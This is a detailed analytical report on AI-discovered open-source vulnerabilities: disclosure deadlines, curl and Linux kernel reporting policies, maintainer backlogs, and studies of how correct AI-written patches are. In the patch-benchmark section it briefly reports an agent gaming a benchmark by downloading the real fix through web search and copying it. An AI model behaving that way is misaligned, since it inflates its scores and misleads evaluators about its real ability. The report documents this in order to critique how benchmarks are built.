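| Deadline at present | 90 days, whether or not a fix exists | 90 days |
| Future deadline | 60 days from 2 February 2027, 30 days from 3 January 2028 | For flaws reported from 1 January 2027, 30 days if high or critical and 45 days otherwise |
| Extensions | None, except in rare hardware cases | 14 days on request, if the maintainers are making progress |
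| Full details after a patch | No extra wait | 30 days under the new rules, previously 45 |

A rough calculation shows why they are in a hurry. If other people learned of 6.4 per cent of flaws every ten days, they would know of roughly 45 per cent after 90 days and 18 per cent after 30. The kernel is an extreme case because so many people scan it, and most people who find its flaws report them instead of using them in attacks. Still, the old deadline was based on risks of a few per cent.

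Project Zero consulted the vendors to which it reports the most bugs. Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) reports their three objections: a sudden change could reveal unfixed bugs to attackers, vendors might have to fix Project Zero's bugs before more severe ones from other finders, and vendors that could not meet the deadline might stop trying. Google's gradual schedule addresses the first objection best. It does less about the second, because a fixed date still draws vendors' attention to Project Zero's bugs.

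Project Zero uses a single deadline, reasoning that a flaw's severity does not change how likely attackers are to find it. This is largely true, but severity does change how much harm they can do, so maintainers with limited time should fix the worst flaws first. Anthropic's separate deadlines encourage that. Project Zero needs them less because it reports only bugs with substantial severity.

Even with a shortened release cycle, curl released the fix for its October flaw 29 days after Anthropic reported it, one day before the 30-day deadline. A project that responded more slowly would miss the deadline, and Anthropic could then publish the flaw before it was fixed.

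Anthropic seems to recognise the danger. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reports that the company has given maintainers another 30 days on serious bugs that had passed the 90-day deadline. Unreviewed findings from OSS Scanner remain exempt. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins thinks stricter deadlines will eventually make maintainers burn out and give up.

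### Reporting kernel bugs in public

The kernel's maintainers decided to stop keeping most AI-found bugs secret. In early May 2026, Tarreau was writing documentation on which bugs belonged on the private security list. Torvalds wanted to go further and make every security bug found by AI public. He argued that a private list makes sense only for secret bugs, and that a bug found with ordinary AI tools is not secret because anyone else can find it the same way. Reporters to the private list also cannot see what others have already sent, so maintainers spend their time answering duplicates and pointing people to fixes from weeks before.

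Tarreau thought this was "only 99.9% true", because skill with the tool and, even more, luck may occasionally lead somebody to a bug that nobody else would find. But he also noticed that most reporters wrongly believed they had done something exceptional.

Under the wording Tarreau proposed on 8 May, reporters should treat any bug they identified with AI assistance as public. They should not publish a reproducer (a program that triggers the bug), but should mention that they have one so that maintainers can ask for it privately. The rule extends an older exception that allowed public reports of bugs anyone could find with a common scanning tool. The kernel's documentation maintainer accepted the changes later that month, according to Tarreau.

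Torvalds's argument is strong for duplicate reports. If three researchers report the same bug within two days, some attackers have probably found it too. But a public report still makes the bug more dangerous, because attackers no longer have to search the kernel's 40 million lines for it.

Withholding the reproducer mainly stops people who lack a strong model. OpenAI's October run showed that agents can write their own reproducers for most suspected kernel flaws, and an attacker with a strong model could do the same from a public report. The rule probably still makes sense for ordinary kernel bugs, because a flooded private list delays every fix. It makes less sense for the rare serious flaw that took real skill to find.

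### Curl's compromise

Curl's maintainers chose a different dividing line. Since 26 October 2026, they have asked people to report LOW and MEDIUM flaws in the project's public issue tracker, and only HIGH and CRITICAL flaws privately on HackerOne, a website for handling vulnerability reports. Anyone unsure of the severity can still report privately, and the maintainers will decide. Over the past few years, they could quickly rate more than 90 per cent of reports below HIGH.

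A rule like the kernel's would not have worked for curl. Stenberg writes that the project received hundreds of vulnerability reports within a few months, and that AI played some part in every one. The maintainers sorted reports by severity, which kept the October flaw secret. If they had treated all AI-found flaws as public, that flaw would have been open to attackers for 29 days before the fix.

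Overload was the main reason for the change, but Stenberg also expects better fixes. Whenever curl announces vulnerabilities, researchers with AI tools immediately search the fixes for mistakes and the nearby code for similar flaws. If they can see the fixes earlier, they may catch those problems before a release. Linux distributions can also follow the fixes sooner.

Stenberg concedes that this gives attackers a "slightly longer window of opportunity". The maintainers merge a fix as soon as it works, but users normally get it only with the next release. Curl's usual cycle is eight weeks, so a fix that is ready at a random moment waits about four weeks on average, in addition to the time spent writing it. Meanwhile, anyone can read about the flaw in the issue tracker. The project publishes the CVE entry and the advisory only on release day, so attackers who watch only the public catalogue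 learn nothing before then, but those who follow curl closely do.

The window matters most to users who install every release promptly. Before the change, they could often update on the day they first heard of a flaw. Now attackers may have known about the flaw for weeks by the time these users can update. For users whose software contains a years-old copy of curl, a few more weeks hardly change the risk.

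Attackers are also unlikely to bother with a public LOW flaw, since many such flaws require unrealistic combinations of options. The main danger is a flaw that the maintainers rate too low. Stenberg replies that researchers almost never understate severity, which fits the inflated ratings in AI reports. But maintainers decide the final rating, and outsiders sometimes disagree sharply, as INCIBE did when it gave a score of 9.8 to a flaw that curl considered LOW. Attackers can also combine minor flaws into a serious attack. Curl's maintainers can raise a report's rating after someone objects, but by then the report is already public.

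## Whether maintainers can fix flaws as fast as they are reported

People who set reporting deadlines assume that somebody has time to write the fix. Curl's maintainers fixed their October flaw within 30 days, but they had to shorten a release cycle for that one report. If reports arrive faster than maintainers can deal with them, the backlog keeps growing even if every report is accurate.

### Twenty-one reports and three patches a day

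Anthropic's totals for 22 May and 2 November 2026 give a rough estimate of how fast the flaws its models find in open-source code are reported and fixed.

| | 22 May | 2 November | Average change per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates found | 23,019 | 37,966 | 91 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 21 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 | 3 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 | 18 |

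Over those 164 days, Anthropic reported flaws more than six times as fast as maintainers released patches for them. If it had stopped reporting on 2 November, maintainers working at the same pace would have needed almost four years to patch the rest.

Patching sped up a little. When Garrity checked in early September, Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patches, or about 3.0 a day since May. Maintainers released about 3.8 a day from then until November. The share of reported flaws with a known patch rose from 6 to 12 per cent.

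These totals combine 680 projects, each with its own queue. The new reports average about one per project per month, which most teams could handle, but Anthropic sends them unevenly. For example, curl got 45 in a single email, and many other people send reports too.

Both rates also contain errors. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went to maintainers before any outside firm had checked them, and Anthropic warns that some of these may be false positives. Curl accepted only five of its 45 November claims as vulnerabilities. A maintainer who rejects a report has dealt with it, but the report still counts among the 4,458 with no known patch.

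The count of patches is probably too low. Maintainers often fix a bug without publishing an advisory, and Anthropic then relies on Claude to detect the fix. The count also excludes fixes that have not yet been released. However, some fixes did not result from Anthropic's reports. Garrity found 18 flaws in the public ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

Counting only the reports that outside firms checked is a cleaner test. Anthropic sent about 1,395 of these between May and November, or 8.5 a day. That is still well over twice the rate of known patches, even if every patch fixed a flaw from this group. The number of real flaws awaiting a patch is almost certainly growing, though by fewer than 18 a day.

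### Why VulnCheck counts fewer fixes

In an audit published by VulnCheck, Garrity counted only 217 fixed flaws in Anthropic's public ledger in November, 15 more than in September. Anthropic had found nearly 12,000 new candidate flaws in between, and Garrity called the result "a staggering failure". Garrity had also traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic by searching CVE records, GitHub advisories, kernel changes and the ledger, and by reading advisories for credits that others might miss.

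The figures of 217, 442 and 629 measure different things. The 629 on Anthropic's dashboard are all the reported flaws that it knows have a released fix. The 217 are only the ledger entries that publicly show a fix. Anthropic reveals a flaw's details in the ledger when the disclosure window closes, which under its old rules was usually 45 days after the patch. Until then, the entry is marked only as "disclosed".

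Infosecurity Magazine reported that the ledger listed 4,866 flaws as reported and 217 as fixed. The total of 5,083 nearly matches the 5,087 reports on the dashboard, so the 412 patched flaws missing from Garrity's count are probably among the 4,866 listed as reported.

However, the 45-day wait explains only part of the gap. All 421 flaws patched by early September should have passed it by 2 November, yet the ledger listed barely half that number as fixed. Anthropic may have withheld some details for longer to protect users, but Garrity's complaint that it updates the ledger late and in batches is a simpler explanation. Either way, the ledger's increase of 15 is a poor measure of how fast maintainers work, because the dashboard's count of patches rose by 208 over the same two months.

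Garrity's count of 442 CVEs is nearly twice Anthropic's count of 230, presumably because Garrity included flaws that the company's researchers had reported outside this programme. CVE counts are a poor measure of fixes, since many projects publish only a GitHub advisory.

Garrity's harshest comparison, 217 fixes against 37,966 candidates, is unfair to maintainers because they cannot fix flaws that nobody has reported. Of the flaws that were reported, 12 per cent are known to have been patched. That is still low enough to support Garrity's main point that Anthropic finds flaws far faster than anyone repairs them.

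### Anthropic's explanations

By 22 May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high or critical flaws that Anthropic had reported. Anthropic said the number was low because most reports were still within their 90-day window, its count missed some silent fixes, and maintainers were already overloaded.

The first reason no longer explains much, because every flaw reported by 22 May had passed its 90 days by 20 August. Even if all 629 patches known in November had fixed flaws from that group of 1,596, only 39 per cent of the group would have been patched after more than five months. The true share must be lower, since some of the patches fixed flaws reported later.

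Anthropic also said that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. That average can only include flaws that maintainers had already patched. It leaves out flaws still waiting for a patch, so it underestimates the wait for a typical report.

Anthropic now says human review is what limits its reporting. By November the outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings as valid, but only 1,862 reviewed findings had reached maintainers. Some of the rest were probably duplicates of known flaws. Anthropic says many others are real flaws that it has not had the capacity to report, so they wait at Anthropic before they reach the maintainers' queue. OSS Scanner shortens that wait by skipping human review, but it adds unreviewed reports to the maintainers' queue.

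Organisations with enough staff fix flaws much faster. Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning tool for businesses, patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in their own code in its first three weeks, about 100 a day. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to companies being able to change their own code without going through volunteers and a private disclosure process.

Chrome's developers found and fixed 1,072 bugs in June. Mozilla, the organisation behind Firefox, fixed 423 security bugs from all sources in April. Pesoli and colleagues point out that the model's findings were useful on that scale because Mozilla already had a system for tracking bugs, testing patches and releasing them. Few of the 680 projects to which Anthropic reports flaws have a comparable system or the staff to run one.

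### The load on kernel maintainers

The Linux kernel has far more developers than most open-source projects, but its maintainers are struggling too. Reports to its private security list had grown from a few a week to several a day by the spring. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* quotes a May message in which Torvalds called the list "almost entirely unmanageable".

Kernel CVEs have risen more slowly. Kroah-Hartman published a graph showing roughly 500 per release for much of the 6.x series, more than 1,000 for version 7.0 and more than 1,500 for 7.2, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* (2026). The headline's 2,000 is a projection for version 7.3.

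The kernel team issues a CVE only after a fix, so these numbers count finished work. With a release every nine or ten weeks, 1,500 fixes per release is more than 20 a day in one project. The count is a poor measure of danger because the team issues CVEs so freely. The kernel had 2,308 CVEs in the first half of 2026, more than any other supplier. Linuxiac's *Linux Tops 2026 CVE Charts, Greg KH Says That's a Good Thing* (2026) reports that Kroah-Hartman attributes this to responsible reporting, which is reasonable because many suppliers fix flaws without publishing them.

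Each fix also makes work for other people. Maintainers of the long-term branches have to copy it into older versions. Kroah-Hartman, under the name gregkh, confirmed that the graph leaves this work out. Companies that run Linux then have to decide what the CVE means for them. In *432 Linux kernel CVEs*, Schaumann (2026) counted 432 entries published within about 31 hours in July. Developers had made the fixes over a longer period, but security teams had to deal with the entries all at once.

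The networking code has been the worst affected, according to Kroah-Hartman in *LLMs and the kernel security process*. Jakub Kicinski, who maintains it, estimated that AI was behind between a third and a half of the 648 networking patches the team had queued for version 7.3, and that these were minor fixes, clean-ups or clarifications. "We are completely overwhelmed," Kicinski wrote. Reviewing even a harmless clean-up takes time that might otherwise go to checking a serious fix. Some maintainers have started deleting old drivers rather than repairing them.

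So far the kernel has absorbed much of this work. Version 7.3 contained 20,260 changes, according to It's FOSS's *Linux 7.4's Merge Window is Huge*. That is about 41 per cent more than the 14,344 Corbet counted in version 6.19. Each release begins with a two-week merge window, when Torvalds accepts new work, followed by several weeks of testing, when he wants only careful fixes. The merge window for 7.4 alone brought in 19,671 changes.

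Torvalds took this as a good sign. *Linux 7.4-rc1 Released With Nice Performance Improvements* (Larabel, 2026) quotes his message saying he was "much happier" to see AI-triggered work arrive during the merge window than as a flood of late fixes. He added that some of the growth might have come from developers expecting 7.4 to receive long-term support.

Three weeks later, Ted Ts'o, who maintains the ext4 file system, sent Torvalds 41,197 new lines in the middle of the testing period anyway. About 38,000 of the changed lines were in test files, which Ts'o had added partly to make AI-generated patches safer to check. Torvalds accepted the code but threatened to ignore the next submission like it, according to Linux Stans' *Why Linus Torvalds Is Furious About an AI-Heavy Linux Pull* (2026). AI-written fixes need more tests, but somebody has to review those tests too, and the testing period is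 a bad time to ask for that.

### Curl's month without vulnerability reports

Curl's seven maintainers could not keep up with the extra vulnerability reports, so in June the project announced that it would handle none from 1 July until the morning of 3 August (curl, 2026). Customers with paid support contracts kept their normal service. The maintainers also delayed the next release by two weeks to leave time for the backlog they expected.

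The curl project had been under heavy pressure for about four months. It could not just discard minor reports, because finders can appeal a rejection through the CVE system, and somebody else may then issue a CVE number. The rules for organisations that issue their own CVE numbers also require an answer within 72 hours for some critical flaws. Stenberg replied that the body above curl in the CVE system could make an emergency assignment if necessary, but nobody needed one.

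In curl's *What the bliss taught us* (2026), Stenberg calls the pause possibly the project's best decision in a long while. Stenberg ignored one report that arrived by private email. Within days the maintainers felt relieved. They reviewed waiting changes, filled gaps in the documentation and worked on neglected code. Ordinary bug reports and proposed changes piled up a little, but the team soon brought them back to normal levels.

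The pause helped the maintainers but did little to reduce the number of reports. Stenberg is also on the security teams of other projects that did not pause, and those projects saw no real drop in reports in July. Curl's October release fixed 22 vulnerabilities, and later that month the project made its less serious reports public. Stenberg wrote then that all the key maintainers felt "strained, overloaded and brought to the brink".

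It is hard to tell whether the pause put users at risk. Stenberg knew of no attacks and thought harm was unlikely. But the serious flaw that curl fixed in October was already in the code in July. Luna Tong found it in September. If Tong had found it in July and had no support contract, the report would have had to wait until August.

Companies worried about the month-long pause could have bought a support contract, but none did, and Stenberg concludes that curl's commercial users were not worried. He may be right, but many companies probably never heard about the pause, and others expect their Linux distribution to deal with curl's flaws. The lack of new contracts may be better evidence of how little attention companies pay to the free software they use.

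### Vetting, money and slower reporting

Outsiders can do more of the work before a report reaches the maintainers, as Trail of Bits engineers do in Patch the Planet. In June OpenAI reported that work on the first 19 projects had produced hundreds of security issues and dozens of merged patches, with many more issues still in private disclosure. Those are good results for a first round, but even with full-time engineers there were several times as many issues as merged patches. OpenAI did not publish how many hours the engineers or the maintainers spent, so it is unclear how much work the programme saves a project.

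Money could pay maintainers to work more hours. Alpha-Omega, which shares Anthropic's $2.5 million donation with OpenSSF, helps maintainers process and sort reports. Pesoli and colleagues assume that an expert costs $100 to $250 an hour, so the donation would buy 10,000 to 25,000 hours, or roughly two to six hours for each reported flaw without a known patch. That would probably be enough to check every report, but not to write, review and release every fix. The two organisations also have other uses for the money, and a grant cannot quickly produce more people who know a particular decoder or network protocol.

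Those who find flaws can also report them more slowly. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report fewer flaws at a time because they needed more time to design patches. The company's policy is to pace large batches, but curl received all 45 of its November claims at once, so Stenberg entered them into the public issue tracker over several days to ease the load on the team.

Slower reporting protects maintainers from a sudden rush of reports, but it leaves flaws in the code for longer, and someone else may find them. Anthropic's coming 30-day deadlines for serious flaws will also make slower reporting harder. Sending the most serious flaws first and holding back the minor ones reduces both problems.

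Better reports do not add to maintainers' work. Stenberg complains that AI-written reports are hundreds of lines long and repetitive, and asks every finder to begin with a short paragraph, written by a person, that explains the problem and its effect. An automated scanner could easily approximate this, though a summary written by a model would not prove that a person had understood the flaw.

### AI review and the kernel's BPF code

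By August, the kernel's developers also had access to several of the strongest AI models, which they use to review patches and filter out invented findings. But Kroah-Hartman barred AI-generated patches, except real security fixes, from the kernel's staging area, which holds drivers that are not yet up to standard.

One of their tools is Sashiko, an AI review system that the Google engineer Roman Gushchin announced in March. It comments on new patches before maintainers accept them. At first it also reported old bugs it found in the surrounding code, so someone who sent a small change could get a list of unrelated problems. In April Gushchin planned to put the old bugs into a database instead, remove duplicates, and sort the entries by source file, so that maintainers could look through them when they had time.

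The most hopeful sign so far comes from BPF, a system for loading small programs into the running kernel. The kernel has to check each program first, and mistakes in the checker can be dangerous. On 8 November Torvalds passed on a note from the BPF maintainer Alexei Starovoitov saying that fixes were arriving faster than new bug reports.

Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* (2026) describes this as more AI-written fixes than bug reports. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Says AI-Assisted Linux Kernel Fixes Are Becoming the Norm* more carefully reports that all fixes together outpaced all new reports. Torvalds said that AI had driven much of that week's work, but not how many of the fixes came from AI. If the claim is right, the BPF developers have started to reduce their backlog.

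Linux Stans' *Linux 7.4-rc2* notes that the announcement included no counts, so the size and duration of the difference are unknown. Torvalds thought that most other parts of the kernel had not reached this point and told readers not to expect too much yet. A few good weeks could also result from a temporary drop in reports.

Early AI review and added tests may help explain why BPF would be first. Chris Mason, a kernel developer at Meta, had been running AI review on BPF and networking patches for some time before Sashiko, which builds on Mason's prompts. Bugs caught in new patches never become reports. Many of Starovoitov's fixes also come with a test, which makes it harder for the same bug to return unnoticed. But networking had the same early start on AI review and its maintainers are still overwhelmed, so review alone cannot explain the difference.

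### Accepted fixes per maintainer-hour

Most published figures are counts of what the models produce. Pesoli and colleagues argue that open-source projects should instead measure accepted fixes per maintainer-hour, which is the number of fixes maintainers accept divided by the hours they spend on all reports, including the ones they reject. A thousand reports that led to ten fixes would score very poorly on this measure, despite the large number of findings.

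It is easier to see how the measure works when it is turned upside down:

maintainer-hours per accepted fix = c/p + r

Here c is the hours needed to check a report, p is the share of reports that lead to a fix, and r is the hours needed to finish a fix, including review, testing and release. If one report in five leads to a fix, maintainers have to check five reports for each fix.

Suppose checking a report takes one hour and finishing a fix takes four. Pesoli and colleagues assume that checking takes between half an hour and two hours.

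| Reports leading to a fix | Hours to finish a fix | Maintainer-hours per accepted fix |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 9.0 |
| 90% | 4 | 5.1 |
| 90% | 2, because a good patch comes with the report | 3.1 |

In the formula, careful vetting raises p, a short report with a working test program lowers c, and a good patch or a reliable AI reviewer lowers r. Grants don't change the hours needed per fix, but they pay for more hours. Curl's pause and slower reporting change neither the hours per fix nor the hours available, although rested maintainers may well work faster and are less likely to quit.

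The result depends heavily on what counts as an accepted fix. Of curl's 45 November claims, 41 described real bugs. If maintainers repaired all 41 at the speeds assumed above, they would spend 209 hours, or about five hours per bug. Only five of the bugs were vulnerabilities, so they would spend about 42 hours per vulnerability. A project that wants better security should probably use the 42-hour figure, and one that also values general reliability might prefer the five-hour figure.

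Pesoli and colleagues want companies to publish the severity of the findings alongside the ratio. This matters because a raw count gives curl's October flaw the same weight as a trivial bug, so a team could improve its ratio by fixing easy bugs and leaving a serious flaw for later.

Their paper also argues that whoever finds a flaw should pay for checking it and for preparing a patch before contacting the maintainers. Patch the Planet largely does this. OSS Scanner leaves the checking to the project, and Stenberg says curl's developers had to write their own fixes more often than they used the suggested ones.

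Nobody has yet published this measure for a real project. Anthropic's dashboard shows how many reports maintainers have acknowledged (3,635) and how many flaws they have patched, but not the hours they spent, and volunteers rarely record their time. A project could get a usable estimate by recording the time its maintainers spend on a random sample of 50 reports. Comparing such samples for Patch the Planet and OSS Scanner would show whether a human check before reporting saves maintainers enough time to justify the check.

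## Whether AI-written patches are correct and complete

On the assumptions above, a good patch attached to a report cuts a maintainer's work per fix from about five hours to three. The saving disappears if the maintainer has to rewrite the patch. If a maintainer accepts a bad patch, users wrongly think they are safe.

### What a patch has to do

Suppose a program displays contact cards. Each card file gives the length of a person's name and then the name itself. The program copies the name into a block of memory with room for 64 characters, without first checking the length. Someone sends the maintainers a card with a 500-character name, which crashes the function that shows cards on the screen.

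The quickest patch makes that function stop if the length is over 64. The card from the bug report no longer crashes the program, and the project's old tests still pass. But the functions that print and export cards copy the name in the same way, so an attacker can still exploit the bug by getting the victim to print the card. The check belongs in the code that reads the file, where one line protects all three functions.

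Even that patch may be wrong. If the card format allows names of up to 255 characters, the program will now reject valid cards, and the right fix is to allocate a bigger block of memory. The project may also have its own function for reading lengths safely, which the maintainers will expect a patch to use.

Human developers make all of these mistakes. Help Net Security's *Multi-patch vulnerability fixes can leave open source exposed* (2026) describes a size check that kernel developers added to the XFS file system. The code treated the size as a number that could be negative, so an attacker could get past the check. A second patch followed 18 days later. In *DRISHTI*, Ramachandran, Csikor and Divakaran (2026) patched one place where free5GC, a program that runs 5G phone networks, reserved as much memory as an incoming message specified. The program still struggled under load, and they then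 found the same mistake in 45 places.

Searching for similar code matters a great deal in the Linux kernel. Red Hat's *Fragnesia and friends when page cache vulnerabilities keep coming back* reports four major privilege escalation flaws in roughly 14 days, all variations of one pattern. In May 2026, one kernel fix led to another flaw.

### How a model writes and checks a patch

When a flaw reached the patch stage of OpenAI's October kernel run, the agents already had a working exploit for it. According to TechRadar, OpenAI then gave the model the relevant source code and told it to run static checks on its patch, follow the practices of nearby code, and look for variants of the flaw.

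A static check can catch slips such as the wrong number type in the XFS repair. Following nearby code might mean taking the same locks in the same order as the rest of the file. The search for variants could find other places that repeat a faulty line.

The exploit can also be used to test the patch, since it should stop working once the patch is applied. That is better evidence than a crash that no longer happens, but it covers only one route to the flaw. After its researchers reviewed the patches, OpenAI sent those for the most serious flaws first, as the kernel community had suggested, and it is working with partners in Patch the Planet to send the rest, Help Net Security reports.

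The model wrote 948 patches, but OpenAI has not published how many the maintainers accepted unchanged, so the run provides little evidence of their quality. The evidence for Firefox is slightly better. ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* reports that GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI unveiled on 5 November, found 81 high-severity flaws in the browser and helped to write patches. Mozilla has since fixed those flaws, though it may have written some of the fixes largely by itself.

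Google DeepMind announced a similar system, CodeMender, in October 2025. CodeMender uses a debugger and other analysis tools to trace a crash to its cause. In one of Google's examples, the crash looked like a buffer overflow, but the mistake was in how the program kept track of nested elements in an XML file. After a model writes a patch, CodeMender tests it, and a second model checks the new code against the old for unintended changes. If it finds any, the first model tries again.

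Google's researchers also reviewed every patch before submitting it. In six months they contributed 72 fixes to open-source projects, some with millions of lines of code. This shows that the system can produce patches maintainers want, but its success rate is unknown because the announcement did not include the number of patches reviewers rejected.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

Much of this work grew out of the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, that ended in August 2025. In the final, seven teams' systems had to find and patch flaws without human help in 54 million lines of code, where the organisers had planted 63 flaws.

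The systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43, at an average cost of $152 per task. They therefore patched 80 per cent of the flaws they found and 68 per cent of all the planted flaws, though Ramachandran and colleagues give 68 per cent as the share of found flaws that were patched.

Automatic checks decided which patches counted, but such checks miss some errors. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a later study of patches from Team Atlanta, which won the contest, and from Claude Code. All of the patches had passed every automatic check, but between 16 and 38 per cent were wrong.

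### Tests that go beyond the reported crash

Two studies from autumn 2026 measured how many patches only stop the reported crash. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, collected 112 old bugs from 84 projects written in C, C++, Go and Rust. The original developers had added a test of how the repaired code should behave when they fixed each bug. The researchers hid these tests from the models and ran them on the models' patches.

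Claude Opus 4.7's patches stopped the crash in 90.2 per cent of cases but passed the developers' tests in only 60.7 per cent. About a third of the patches that stopped the crash therefore failed those tests. The projects' older tests caught few of these failures, since 94.6 per cent of the patches passed them.

A bug in PHP's range() function, which produces a list of values between two limits, shows how this happens. The function crashed when one limit was a number and the other an empty list. One possible patch rejects any unusual combination of limits, which stops the crash and passes PHP's existing tests. But PHP programmers may legitimately mix a number with a number written as text, and this patch would break their websites. That breakage doesn't help an attacker, so a patch can fail a developers' test even though it closed the flaw.

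*PatchBench* separates the two kinds of failure. Shen and colleagues chose 213 flaws in C and C++ projects where the crash happens in a different part of the program from its cause. They moved each flaw into a newer version of its project and altered the code around it, so that a model could not reproduce the published fix from memory. They then fuzzed the program to get more inputs that trigger the same flaw, and harmless inputs that should give the same results with the model's patch as with a carefully checked reference patch.

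| System | Stops the reported crash | Stops related crashes too | Keeps normal behaviour | Passes all checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 70.9% | 59.2% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 68.1% | 56.8% |
| Atlantis (Team Atlanta, first in DARPA's contest) | 92.0% | 70.9% | 66.7% | 48.4% |
| Buttercup (Trail of Bits, second) | 72.3% | 58.2% | 64.8% | 42.7% |
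| RoboDuck (Theori, third) | 46.5% | 39.9% | 51.6% | 29.6% |

The general coding agents beat the contest systems, even though the contest systems ran on newer models in this study than in 2025. A budget five times as large hardly raised the success rate. All 11 systems failed on the same 67 tasks.

One of the study's examples comes from mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language. When a function call has 15 or more arguments, mruby is supposed to pack them into a single list. Because of a wrong number in the compiler, it sometimes left 15 arguments unpacked, then treated an ordinary value as the address of a list when it ran the program. The developers corrected the number. An AI agent instead added a check, at the point of the crash, that the value was a list. Other functions that read arguments still crashed. Worse, if the first argument happened to be a list, it passed the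 check and mruby calculated a wrong answer without any warning.

The 59 per cent in the table probably understates how well models do on ordinary flaws, since Shen and colleagues picked cases in which the crash report points to the wrong place. Requiring a patch to produce the same output as the reference patch may also rule out some acceptable repairs. On an easier benchmark of 300 known flaws, Codex stopped 97.3 per cent of the crashes. But about a quarter of the agents' patches on that benchmark closely resembled the developers' own, and Shen and colleagues suspect that the models had memorised them. Some may be similar simply because a missing size check often has only one natural repair.

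The quality of AI-written patches also depends heavily on the guidance people give the model. Researchers at the password-manager company 1Password had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 write 6,080 patches for six recent vulnerabilities. According to TechRadar's *Shock horror*, 26 per cent of the patches fully solved the problem, 49.3 per cent left at least one way to exploit it, and 20.1 per cent fixed the flaw but changed how the program behaved. The success rate rose to 65 per cent with good guidance and fell to 15.2 per cent with wrong guidance. Six flaws are too few to establish a general success rate, even with thousands of patches. The effect of guidance is more useful to know, because a maintainer can often say in two sentences where a fix belongs.

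Newer models do better. Among the Claude models that Le and colleagues tested, the share of patches that passed the developers' tests rose from 43.8 per cent with Sonnet 4.0 to 48.2 per cent with Sonnet 4.5 and 60.7 per cent with Opus 4.7. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since. But these scores are easy to inflate. With web search switched on, one agent downloaded the real fix within its first four actions and copied its approach. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026) reports that all five existing benchmarks built for AI agents had at least one similar weakness.

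Neither benchmark tested human programmers who hadn't seen the fix on the same bugs. The original developers' patch counts as correct by definition, so the benchmarks don't measure how often developers get a fix wrong. Shen and colleagues did find official security fixes that left the underlying cause in place, and they excluded those cases.

### AI-labelled fixes in public advisories

Benchmarks use old bugs, but developers also use AI to fix new ones. Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Agents on the Patch Path*, looked for such fixes in GitHub's database of security advisories, which supplies the automatic alerts that many developers rely on. In September 2026 they downloaded all 35,774 advisories that GitHub's staff had reviewed and searched the history of 7,643 projects for signs of AI coding agents. The clearest sign was a line in a change's description crediting a tool such as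 Claude or Copilot. Of the changes with such signs, they kept only those that an advisory cites, usually because the change fixes the flaw.

After a manual check, 469 advisories remained. The check removed 29 that credited a human contributor called Devin, which is also the name of an AI agent. Of the remaining advisories, 448 credited AI directly, and Claude appeared in 306 of those. The other 21 cited a change that only added settings or instructions for an AI tool.

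Two of the advisories date from 2024, 36 from 2025 and 431 from the first nine months of 2026. From July to September, they made up between 6.4 and 9.9 per cent of all reviewed advisories each month. The true share is probably higher, since many developers don't credit their tools and some projects lose the credit line when they merge a change. Slightly more than half of the flaws were high or critical, a similar proportion to other advisories from the same months, so developers are not using AI only for trivial repairs.

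GitHub took about as long to review these advisories as others, with a median of 7.4 days compared with 6.0 for advisories that came through GitHub's own reporting system. Review times rose for all advisories during 2026. GitHub's review covers details such as the affected versions but does not test the patch, and Segal and colleagues did not test the patches either. They warn that some of the cited changes may be tests or backports. The study is therefore evidence of how much developers use AI on security fixes, not of how well it works.

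The security firm Terra Security came closer to measuring patch quality by counting fixes that a later advisory describes as incomplete or possible to bypass. ITPro's *Hackers are using patches to create vulnerability ‘maps’* reports that the share of open-source fixes needing another fix within 90 days rose from below 0.5 per cent to 2.3 per cent after March 2026.

Terra does not blame AI-written patches for the rise in the failure rate, and they are unlikely to be the main cause. Segal's AI-labelled fixes made up 4.1 per cent of advisories in 2026, so roughly half of them would have had to break within three months to add about two percentage points to the rate. Unlabelled AI patches could account for more, but nobody knows how many there are.

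A likelier cause is that more people now check the fixes, as Stenberg has noticed at curl. Help Net Security's *Incomplete security patches show hackers where to look next* (2026) reports that fixes for flaws the US government lists as under attack turn out to be broken about four times as often as other fixes from the same suppliers. Oren Yomtov, a researcher at Terra, thinks this is because people check those fixes more closely. If so, many earlier fixes were probably just as incomplete and nobody noticed.

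The type of flaw also affects whether a patch works. Fixes that rely on a list of forbidden inputs often fail. In March the developers of the webmail program Roundcube blocked links to private network addresses, but an attacker could write the same address in another form, and closing the gaps took three more CVEs. Flaws of this kind, which let an attacker choose an address for a server to fetch, made up 11.1 per cent of Segal's AI-labelled group and 5.4 per cent of comparable advisories. A fair comparison of AI and human patches would have to account for this difference.

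### What curl and the kernel require

Curl's maintainers have judged AI patches for unfixed flaws in their own code. They mostly wrote their own fixes for OSS Scanner's November findings, but Stenberg found some of the proposed patches almost exactly right. Eleven of the 41 real problems were still unfixed when he described the batch.

The most instructive patch would have created the vulnerability it was meant to fix. It would have passed a test based on the model's own report, and only someone who knew how curl should behave could see the mistake.

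The maintainers' repair of the October use-after-free drew on their knowledge of the project. For several years they had been replacing stored memory addresses inside curl with identification numbers that the program looks up each time, so that the lookup can fail safely if a transfer has ended. This is slightly slower but protects against many related mistakes. Nothing in the crash report alone would lead a model to suggest it.

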